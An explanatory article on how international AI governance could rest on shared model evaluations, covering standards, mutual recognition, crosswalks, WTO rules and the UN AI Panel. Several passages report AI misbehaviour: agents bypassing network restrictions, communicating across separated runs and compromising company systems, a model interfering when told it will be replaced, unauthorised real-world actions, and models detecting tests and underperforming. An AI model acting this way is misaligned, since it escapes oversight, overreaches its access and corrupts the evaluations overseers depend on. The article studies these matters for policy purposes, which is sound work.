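# International AI governance frameworks built on shared evaluation evidence

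## AI evaluations, technical standards and the ways countries align their rules

International AI governance frameworks built on shared evaluation evidence are arrangements under which several countries base their rules for artificial intelligence on common tests of AI models, so that a result from one country counts in another. Most exist so far only as proposals. The case for them rests on the fact that a developer can release one model in dozens of countries on the same day, but each country applies its own law and each regulator may want its own tests. Regulators of chemicals, aircraft and medicines faced a similar problem decades ago and partly solved it. Much of the vocabulary of the AI debate comes from them, and the rest comes from machine-learning researchers and government testing institutes. Several of these institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI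 Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes and private testing firms run other evaluations. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Four kinds of evaluation come up often.

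A capability test measures the best a model can do. A tester might give the model a hundred computer systems with known security holes, let it run commands, and count how many it breaks into.

A safeguard test measures how well a model's defences withstand attack. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, and testers try to get past both. A team of specialists might spend forty hours trying to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, recording which methods worked and how long each took to find.

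A test of behavioural tendency measures what a model does when it has several options and hasn't been told which to choose. The tester might set the model up as an office assistant, let it find an email saying it will be replaced that afternoon, and count how often it interferes across 500 runs.

A human uplift study has people as its subjects. Researchers might take 200 novices, give a random half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how many in each half complete a laboratory procedure.

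Different kinds of evaluation results support different conclusions. A capability score is a lower bound, because another tester with better prompts or tools may get more out of the same model. This work, called elicitation, involves prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows what it can do. Safeguard tests, by contrast, may overstate how well a model is protected, because forty hours of failed attacks show only that those testers did not find a vulnerability in that time. A single successful attack is enough to prove that one exists. The number of times a model misbehaves in a simulated office depends on how the scenario is set up and on whether the model can tell that it is being tested.

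The statistical uncertainty in uplift studies can be large. Suppose 30 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is ten percentage points, but with groups of that size the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22 points. The result is therefore consistent with the model giving no help or doubling the success rate.

A score alone is of little use to a foreign regulator. Evaluation evidence is the result together with the method, settings and uncertainty needed to interpret it. Regulators need this evidence most when a rule contains a threshold, the level of a measured property at which the rule requires action. If a law requires extra safeguards for any model that breaks into at least 30 of 100 test systems, a tester who allows ten attempts at each system and one who allows a single attempt may reach opposite legal conclusions about the same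 model. Results are comparable when a reader can attribute differences between them to the models rather than to the testers.

### Standards, conformity assessment and accreditation

A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies how to make, manage or test something. Expert committees write most international standards under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations. ISO and IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. The World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, uses "standard" for voluntary documents and "technical regulation" for mandatory ones. A standard is not binding by itself, but it usually gains force when a law or purchasing contract cites it.

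Conformity assessment is testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets a requirement. Manufacturers can do it themselves and sign a supplier's declaration of conformity. Regulators who want more assurance ask for a third party, such as an independent laboratory, inspector or certifier. In accreditation, an authorised body examines the laboratory or certifier and formally confirms its competence. For an electric kettle, a committee writes the safety standard, a laboratory tests the kettle against it, and the accreditation body visits the laboratory but doesn't need to examine the kettle.

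Accreditation matters most across borders, where a regulator can seldom inspect the laboratory in person. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes voluntary networks in which accreditation bodies and certifiers recognise one another's competence on the basis of ISO standards. These networks place no obligation on governments, but they give a regulator a reason to believe a certificate from an unfamiliar laboratory.

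AI already has a complete system of standards, certification and accreditation, but it certifies organisations, not models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its work on AI. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them (ISO, *Information technology*, 2023). A certification firm audits the organisation and issues the certificate, which IEC (2025) classes as third-party conformity assessment. A companion standard published in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and accreditation bodies use it to assess those certifiers (ISO, 2025).

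A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown an auditor that it runs an AI management system. The certificate does not cover any particular model, so it includes no hacking score and no assurance that a filter will stop a determined attacker. Two companies can both hold valid certificates while one sells a far more dangerous model than the other. Product certification is separate and falls under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although ISO says a wider product scheme could include the management-system rules. A country that accepted every foreign ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would learn a good deal about how foreign developers organise themselves, but it would still have to find out what their models can do.

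### Five ways to align rules

Officials and researchers often use "interoperability" for all forms of alignment. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (2026), a United Nations University study of China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, calls it a central goal of AI governance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report from a Montreal research centre, defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. A footnote adds that harmonisation, similarity and interoperability all lead to much the same result, a simpler regulatory landscape. That may be precise enough for a company struggling to navigate the rules, but an official deciding whether to accept a foreign test needs finer distinctions, because each form of alignment requires a country to give up something different.

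A hypothetical AI model is sold in three countries that have not aligned their rules. Country A, where the developer is based, tests models on 100 hacking tasks and requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 30 or more. Country B has its own 100 tasks and a threshold of 50. The model solves 40 of A's tasks and 45 of B's, so it needs extra safeguards in A but not in B. Country C has no hacking test and instead requires developers to check their customers' identities and monitor accounts for misuse.

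| Form of alignment | What the countries do | What happens to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical rules | All three enact A's test and A's threshold of 30 | It scores 40 and needs extra safeguards everywhere, though B and C may still insist on running the test themselves |
| Common test method, different rules | All three run A's test in the same way, and each decides what follows from a given score | The 40 triggers A's rule; B and C read the same 40 and apply their own |
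| Mutual recognition of test results | B and A each name laboratories in the other country that they trust to run their tests | A laboratory in A runs both tests, and B accepts the 45 without a repeat |
| Equivalence | C studies A's safeguards and finds that they protect its public as well as its own rule does | With A's safeguards in place, it goes on sale in C without identity checks |
| Crosswalk | Officials publish a table that matches C's monitoring duty to a line in A's safeguard rules | The developer reuses some paperwork, and no country has to accept anything |

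Harmonisation, which means making rules or test methods the same, covers the top two rows. Identical rules are politically much harder to agree on, because B must accept A's view of how much hacking ability is too much. With a common test method, B can keep its own view, but it set its threshold of 50 for its old tasks. The same model scored five points lower on A's tasks, so B would have to work out again which score on the new test marks the danger it had in mind.

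Correia de Brito and colleagues explain that under the mutual recognition agreements governments usually sign, the importing country recognises only that certain foreign bodies are competent to test against its own requirements. It keeps its safety objectives, technical rules and test procedures. In the example, the laboratory in A has to learn B's test and run it as B prescribes. The developer deals with one laboratory instead of two, but the laboratory still runs two tests. One test is enough for both countries only when they also share a test method.

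Correia de Brito and colleagues found more than 130 agreements of this limited sort. Mutual recognition of the rules themselves, under which goods lawful in one country are in principle lawful in the other, existed only within the European Union and between Australia and New Zealand. Both arrangements depended on deep economic integration and on common institutions above the regulators.

A finding of equivalence also covers the substance of rules, but it is not reciprocal. The importing country decides that a different foreign rule achieves the same level of protection as its own, and it can do this product by product. C can find A's safeguards equivalent even if A considers C's identity checks inadequate. Equivalence is also the hardest of the five judgements to make from test scores alone, because C has to compare a limit on what a model will do with a check on who is using it.

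### The crosswalk between NIST and AI Verify

Crosswalks, which map one framework onto another, are the most common form of alignment in AI governance and require the least from governments. The best-known crosswalk links the US AI Risk Management Framework with Singapore's AI Verify. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published the former in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations, with four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies use to assess their own systems against eleven principles, including transparency, robustness and fairness. The two agencies published the crosswalk in October 2023. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI),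 describes it as the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another.

NIST (2023) issued a table of nineteen rows, each pairing a category from the American framework with the numbers of the matching AI Verify checks. The row closest to evaluation is Measure 2, under which organisations evaluate AI systems for trustworthy characteristics. It lists checks from all eleven of AI Verify's principles, so a developer's work for Measure 2 may count nearly everywhere in Singapore's framework.

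*Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), attributes this looseness to the documents' different purposes: the American framework is a guide to managing risk, while AI Verify is a way to test a system and the practices around it. It also mentions a gap that matters more for shared evidence. The crosswalk includes AI Verify's process checks, which cover whether a company has done and documented something, but leaves out the technical tests that the toolkit runs on the model, because the American framework has no toolkit to match them with. FPF notes that companies can still use the results of these tests. The American guidance suggests that they examine how performance varies across groups of people, and AI Verify's fairness test produces figures of that kind. But AI Verify gives no pass or fail, so even a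 complete set of its results contains no verdict for a foreign regulator to recognise.

NIST (2025) hosts a second, more detailed crosswalk, which links individual actions in NIST's profile for generative AI, the branch that includes chatbots and image generators, to AI Verify checks. The mapping is not one-to-one, since a single accountability check, number 9.10.1, corresponds to nineteen different NIST actions. The seven-page document lists pairs of codes but no scores, test settings or thresholds.

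Other countries and companies have built crosswalks to the same American framework. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists them, including one with a South Korean guidebook, two with Japan's guidelines for business (the first on terminology, the second on concepts five months later) and one by Microsoft with ISO/IEC 42001. NIST cautions that a listing implies neither endorsement nor that either document fully covers the other. The American framework has become a sort of hub, which saves labour, but combining crosswalks to compare two other documents is unreliable. If a Korean item matches three American ones and each of those matches four Singaporean ones, a reader comparing the Korean and Singaporean documents this way gets up to twelve possible matches and no guidance on which of them fits.

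The official crosswalks also mostly connect voluntary documents, and there are fewer links between binding rules. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* describes EU and Colorado risk categories that do not match and a growing number of certification schemes, with no mutual recognition agreements or official crosswalks to connect them.

Some researchers would replace such tables with files that software can read. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose an "AI risk manifest" that travels with a system across borders. Its core covers bias, energy and data provenance. Developers would report at least one overall fairness measure and one for subgroups. They would also report the energy the system uses in operation, measured on a fixed task and stated hardware, and the energy used in the final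 training run. Finally, they would summarise where the training data came from and under which licences. Regulators in different countries would read the same file and apply their own limits.

The precedent for the proposed manifest is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It spread without a treaty, because a US executive order and then government purchasing rules required it. The proposal acknowledges the limits of another precedent, ISO 27001, the information-security standard that helped companies comply with European data protection law. That standard governs how a company runs its processes, while a manifest has to describe how a model behaves, and a model may behave differently on prompts that nobody tried at certification. This seems right, and it also bears on what the manifest contains. Energy use and data licences are comparatively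 easy to put in a standard field. Dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards are not among the three core parts, though those results depend most on who did the testing and how hard they tried. A file format can record a test's settings along with its score, which would be a real improvement on a table of codes, but it cannot remove differences in skill between testers.

### What the World Trade Organization asks of its members

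The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade already contains obligations of varying strength on most of these forms of alignment. The obligation on standards is fairly firm. Where a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, members must use it as a basis for their technical regulations, unless it would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate objective such as safety or national security. A regulation that follows an international standard in pursuit of such an objective is also presumed, unless shown otherwise, to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade. The obligation on equivalence is weaker, requiring members to give "positive consideration" to accepting different foreign regulations if they are satisfied that these fulfil their own objectives. Members must also ensure that foreign test results are accepted whenever possible, even if the foreign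 procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. They may first want to consult about the competence of the foreign testers, for which accreditation counts as a sign, and they may limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting country designates. The agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks.

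It is uncertain how far this applies to AI, because the agreement covers products and excludes services. A model inside a car or a medical scanner is part of a product, but most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks much more like using a service. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a working paper, examines the legal difficulties of applying the agreement to AI. Even where the agreement applies, members need not disclose information if they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. A government could easily use this exception to withhold the details of a bioweapons or hacking evaluation.

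### The arithmetic of shared testing

Sharing test results under one multilateral agreement reduces both the testing and the number of agreements that countries need. If ten jurisdictions each test the same five models, they run 10 × 5 = 50 test campaigns. If all ten accept one result for each model, 5 campaigns are enough. Linking every pair of *n* jurisdictions takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bilateral agreements, so ten jurisdictions need 45 bilateral agreements or one multilateral agreement.

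The number of tests falls from 50 to 5 only if countries use a common method as well as accept each other's results. If they accept results but keep ten different national tests, a trusted laboratory still has to run all ten on each model, so the total stays at 50, though fewer laboratories do the testing. Mutual recognition has the same limit for goods. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that most of the cost of technical barriers comes from differences between the rules, which an ordinary mutual recognition agreement does not change.

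Agreements also require regulators to assign scarce specialists to negotiate and maintain them, and to keep trusting each other's laboratories and accreditation for as long as the arrangement lasts. Even after signing, an agreement may not fully work. Of the six sectors in the 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union, only two were working when Correia de Brito and colleagues wrote. For ten countries, one multilateral agreement may be no easier to reach than the 45 bilateral ones needed to connect every pair, because all ten governments have to accept the same text, while two that already trust each other can sign quickly. Alternatively, nine countries could each sign with the tenth, but this connects all ten only if they agree that acceptance passes through that hub.

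Running the five shared campaigns takes skilled testers and close access to the model, which governments have in very unequal measure. A country with no testing institute may have to choose between a foreign result and no result, so the 50 separate campaigns in the comparison would never all have taken place. Models also change after release. If each of the five developers issues four substantial updates a year, the shared total rises from 5 campaigns to 20 and the separate total from 50 to 200. The ratio stays the same, but the few testers everyone relies on have four times the work. For ordinary products, the WTO agreement limits reassessment after a change to what is necessary to establish that the product still conforms. Working out how much retesting that means for an AI model is a technical problem, because a modest update can change abilities that nobody meant to alter.

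Repeating a test can also catch dangerous abilities that the first test missed, a benefit the sums leave out. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability. If ten countries rely on one campaign, there is a one-in-five chance that all ten miss it. A second campaign by a fully independent team cuts that to one in twenty-five. Testing five models twice each takes 10 campaigns, still 40 fewer than if every country tested alone. Real teams that follow a common method will share some of its blind spots, so the true gain would be smaller and would depend on how far the second team could depart from the first team's procedure.

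## The argument that shared evidence makes agreement possible

Sharing tests would save money and scarce staff, but many supporters of shared evidence hope that it will also bring governments closer to agreement. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, told a new UN panel of scientists in March 2026 that its work would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts" and from there to workable solutions. Written out in steps, the argument has five premises:

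1. Some risks from AI cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone.
2. Governments disagree about AI rules partly because they hold different beliefs about the facts.
3. Common evidence would narrow those differences in belief.
4. Governments with similar beliefs find common rules easier to accept.
5. The evidence can arrive before the decisions it should inform.

Most of the weight rests on the fourth premise, and the history of environmental treaties tests it better than anything in AI so far.

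### Assessments and test results

Experts who write a scientific assessment collect the published studies on a question, weigh them, and set out what researchers know and where they disagree, but they run no new tests. A test result applies to one version of one model under stated settings. A government can learn from an assessment that models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, which is a reason to regulate how developers test. But somebody has to test the model going on sale next month to find out whether it does this.

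The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relied on two kinds of evidence. Atmospheric scientists' assessments gave governments a reason to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The limits used a measured property of each substance, its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage done by a tonne of it with the damage done by a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-113 has a value of 0.8 in the treaty, so making 100 tonnes of it counts as 80 towards a country's limit. Every country can use the same value because CFC-113 is the same molecule everywhere, whereas an AI model's evaluation score depends partly on who tests it.

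Two groups of experts now write international assessments of AI. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned one series of these assessments. Its latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

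The other group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel). The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. They write one report a year, plus thematic briefs when they see a need. Their reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and their mandate excludes military AI. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that Guterres proposed the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates. Their term runs until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

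The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which the Panel presents its annual report to governments and other participants. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that at the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister said effective governance meant connecting different approaches through shared standards and evidence, without making them uniform. The Dialogue does not negotiate treaties, so even if everything goes well, the formal route from the Panel's evidence to a binding rule is long. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* page places the second meeting in New York in May 2027. The chairs of that meeting will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and at that review the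 General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

### Risks across borders and disputes over facts

Many AI harms stay within one country. A national regulator can act against a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that deepens a user's depression. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that ordinary corporate liability is enough to justify action even in the incident the Panel chose for its first thematic brief.

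That incident nevertheless supports the first premise. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, the Panel examines what happened when OpenAI trained and tested AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) on cybersecurity work. Between May and July, the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Agents that can compromise another company's systems over the internet could as easily reach a company abroad. Models that anyone can download are a simpler case, because the developer cannot recall them after release and its decision to release them affects every other country. The premise holds for risks like these, but "AI governance" usually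 covers many more.

The usual objection to the second premise is that governments disagree because their interests differ. In the ozone negotiations of the mid-1980s, both sides had access to the same science, but each proposed what would cost it least. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community had a cap on production capacity that left it room to produce more, and it wanted a cap for everyone. In the debate over the AI Panel, China asked for capacity-building to be a "core issue" (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The American representative said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to authoritarian influence. Neither position depends on what AI models can do. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific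 Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, adds that political assumptions shape even what gets called a risk or an opportunity, and no measurement will settle conflicts between values.

The premise holds if differences in belief explain even part of the disagreement, and they plainly do. The Panel notes in its September brief that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation through AI plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate. Ministers advised by one group will want different rules from ministers advised by the other, even if they care about the same things. A government with an industry to protect can also cite doubt about the facts as its reason for refusing a rule, and better evidence would at least make that harder.

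### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how shared evidence might change governments' beliefs. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) describes networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Officials turn to them when facing a technical problem they do not understand. If the experts in several capitals belong to the same network, their governments receive similar advice and start to define the problem, and their own interests, in similar ways. In a companion article on CFCs, Haas traced much of the American push for a strong ozone treaty to atmospheric scientists and to sympathetic officials in the US government and the UN Environment Programme.

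Karen Litfin disputed this reading in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that the science did not determine policy by itself, and that "knowledge brokers", often mid-level officials, selected and framed it to favour precaution. The Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists reported in 1985, made that framing persuasive, even though the negotiators had formally agreed to leave the hole aside because it was still unexplained. James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, replied to Haas in 1992 that experts who agree are still only one coalition and have to defeat or win over those who would block a deal. Governments also choose their advisers, so a government that follows its experts may have picked experts who suited it. Haas's account holds up best against these objections as a claim about the early stages of a problem, when governments have not yet worked out what they want.

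AI governance is at about that stage, but its experts do not form a single community in Haas's sense. They share many methods but disagree about which risks are gravest and what to do about them. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still differ. They agree more easily on what to study. In May 2026, Singapore convened researchers to produce *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists the problems that most need work.

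All 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, including two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian, affirm broad agreement with the findings of its preliminary report (2026), which include the poor state of AI evaluation. Experts from rival countries can evidently endorse the same text, but whether their governments will believe it depends largely on whether those governments trust the Panel. Several had doubts from the start. The United States complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia. A government that thinks a source is biased may discount its findings, or even take them as a reason to believe the opposite.

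### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent of industry or governments. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of members' interests. They object that readers cannot check for capture, though they say these omissions are not evidence of it. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

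Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, raises related problems in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and the General Assembly left open who would write the Panel's rules of procedure because governments could not agree on them. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, Byline Times) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts.

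The Panel has not answered these critics directly, but its published statements address some of their concerns. It says that its members had full discretion over the preliminary report and have promised to take no instructions from any government or other source. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the September brief, it adds that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. These statements answer concerns about government influence fairly well, but concerns about industry influence much less well. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term, but not to publish them. The Umeå researchers contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The Panel could adopt that practice with little difficulty.

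Their other main charge is that the Panel describes AI progress with benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers design most safety tests of their own models. The charge is partly fair. The Panel took its main chart of scores from the research group Epoch AI, and for the September brief it could use an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, alongside disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face. But outsiders can often investigate only what a company lets them see, and the Panel does not explain how it corrects for that.

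Tucker and colleagues returned to the subject in October, objecting that the Panel had treated a corporate failure as a failure of the model and had described agents as though they had motives. The Panel had anticipated some of this. It noted that words such as "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour that followed from companies' choices, and in its press release it called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. The remaining disagreement is about emphasis. It matters because a government that sees the incident as negligence will turn to its courts, while one that sees it as loss of control may seek a treaty.

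### Ozone, climate and the step from belief to rules

Suppose a safeguard rule would cost each country $2 billion a year and prevent a disaster that would cost each $100 billion. Country A puts the yearly chance of the disaster at 1%, an expected loss of $1 billion, and rejects the rule. Country B puts it at 5%, an expected loss of $5 billion, and wants the rule. If shared evidence brings both estimates to 3%, the expected loss is $3 billion and both accept. If it brings both to 1.5%, both refuse, so they agree to have no rule. Country C, home to the leading developers, would lose $10 billion a year in business under the rule, so it would refuse even at 3%. Even A and B might each prefer to stay out and let the other pay for safeguards that protect both. Similar beliefs therefore help only when the costs are also low enough and countries have a reason not to free-ride.

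The ozone case met these conditions. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Every member of the UN has since ratified the treaty.

Climate scientists had a larger organisation and, in time, stronger evidence. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. In 1995 the IPCC found a "discernible" human influence on the climate, in 2007 it judged it very likely that humans had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Over the same period, governments' commitments became weaker. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrial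 countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, which covers far more countries, each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 60% higher in 2023 than in 1990.

Cost explains much of the difference. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that American officials expected ozone controls to benefit the United States by far more than they cost, even if it acted alone, but expected Kyoto to cost the country more than it gained. The ozone treaty also discouraged free-riding by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer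 countries comply.

The design of the assessments also had some effect. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits much of the rapid tightening to technical panels on which industry engineers worked out which uses of CFCs could end and how soon. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the result, though Haas argued in 2004 that science has more influence when scientists reach their conclusions at a distance from politics. The AI Panel's reports do not go through line-by-line approval, so governments can disown them more easily. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, suggested a compromise in which a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes.

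What the evidence is about also matters. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups of volunteers could avert a shared loss if their combined contributions reached a threshold. Players who knew where the threshold was generally coordinated and avoided the loss, even if they were unsure how large it would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was. If governments behave the same way, evidence about the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous would do more to help them agree than further evidence about how bad a disaster could be. According to the Panel, developers have set most current thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification.

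Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers. The Panel counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. But its economic value is closer to that of fossil fuels, and a country that gives up a capable model has no harmless substitute. Shared evidence is therefore more likely to produce agreement on less burdensome measures, such as common tests and incident reports, than on limits to what developers may build.

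### Whether the evidence can arrive in time

The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who can act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence and find that it is too late. Oweke notes that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. The top score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, so an AI assessment on the IPCC's timetable would mostly describe obsolete models.

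The Panel works much faster. It produced its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting, and its brief on the OpenAI incident within about two months of the events. But this speed means less checking. Oweke says thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel released the September brief unedited.

The Montreal Protocol suggests another way around the dilemma. Governments signed it before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Results from the research flights that linked the hole to chlorine from CFCs came out weeks later. Governments agreed to initial cuts and provided for new assessments at least every four years, which let them tighten the limits as knowledge improved. This approach suits AI rules that governments can revise, such as testing requirements. It does not help with decisions about whether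 to release a dangerous model for download, because governments cannot reverse the release after a later assessment.

Test results have an advantage over assessments because they can arrive before a release, but both groups of experts find serious gaps in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are limited and lack standardisation. Some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, so tests before release would miss them. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use and behave differently.

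The Panel lists further problems with evaluation evidence. Government experts see mainly the test data that developers choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of others, so those tests cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform on it, whether or not a person has told it to. Testing one agent at a time misses what happens when several interact. Safeguards also fail more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a result from an English-language test may be weak evidence of safety in East Africa. The Panel concludes that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone.

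The agreement between the two groups is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as its source for both the evidence dilemma and the gap between what developers and governments know. The Panel also finds that jurisdictions have no comparable evaluation standards, which is the gap that matters most for common rules.

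## What makes test results from different countries comparable

Suppose two government institutes test the same AI model on questions from the same pool, and Institute A reports 62% correct while Institute B reports 70%. If both countries regulate models that score 65% or higher, the model is regulated in B's country but not in A's. The eight-point gap might come from chance, from how each institute ran the test, or from a difference between the versions of the model they received. Neither government can safely use the other's result until it knows what caused the gap.

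### What has to match

Test results from two institutes are comparable only if both measured the same property. "Cyber capability" can mean answering exam questions on network security, finding flaws in source code or breaking into a running system, and a model may be good at one and poor at another. Safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to try to show that a system is acceptably safe, have the same problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's.

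Countries have to use the same test items, or at least draw them at random from one pool, because people are poor judges of what will be difficult for a model. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, covers 22 models' results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results, and the models did worse on chemistry than on physics or biology. An institute that happened to pick more chemistry questions would report a lower score for the same model. Errors in the answer key can also distort results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes such errors in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, where agents that solved a task confidently looked overconfident because the key was wrong.

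The prompts and tools used in each test also have to match. The Princeton researchers, who studied 14 models, found that agents often handled a failed connection well but had trouble when the same request was worded differently. Internet access and the developer's safeguards can also change a result completely. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute saw agents take unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for products on sale. An institute that tested the ordinary product would probably get a different number, and both numbers could be correct.

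Elicitation effort is harder to match because much of it is skill, but some parts can be counted, such as the number of attempts a model is allowed. A model that solves a task in 20% of independent attempts has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). An institute that counts the best of five attempts will therefore report a much higher score than one that allows a single attempt. Institutes can also easily record how many days specialists spent improving the prompt, but the specialists' skill is hard to record.

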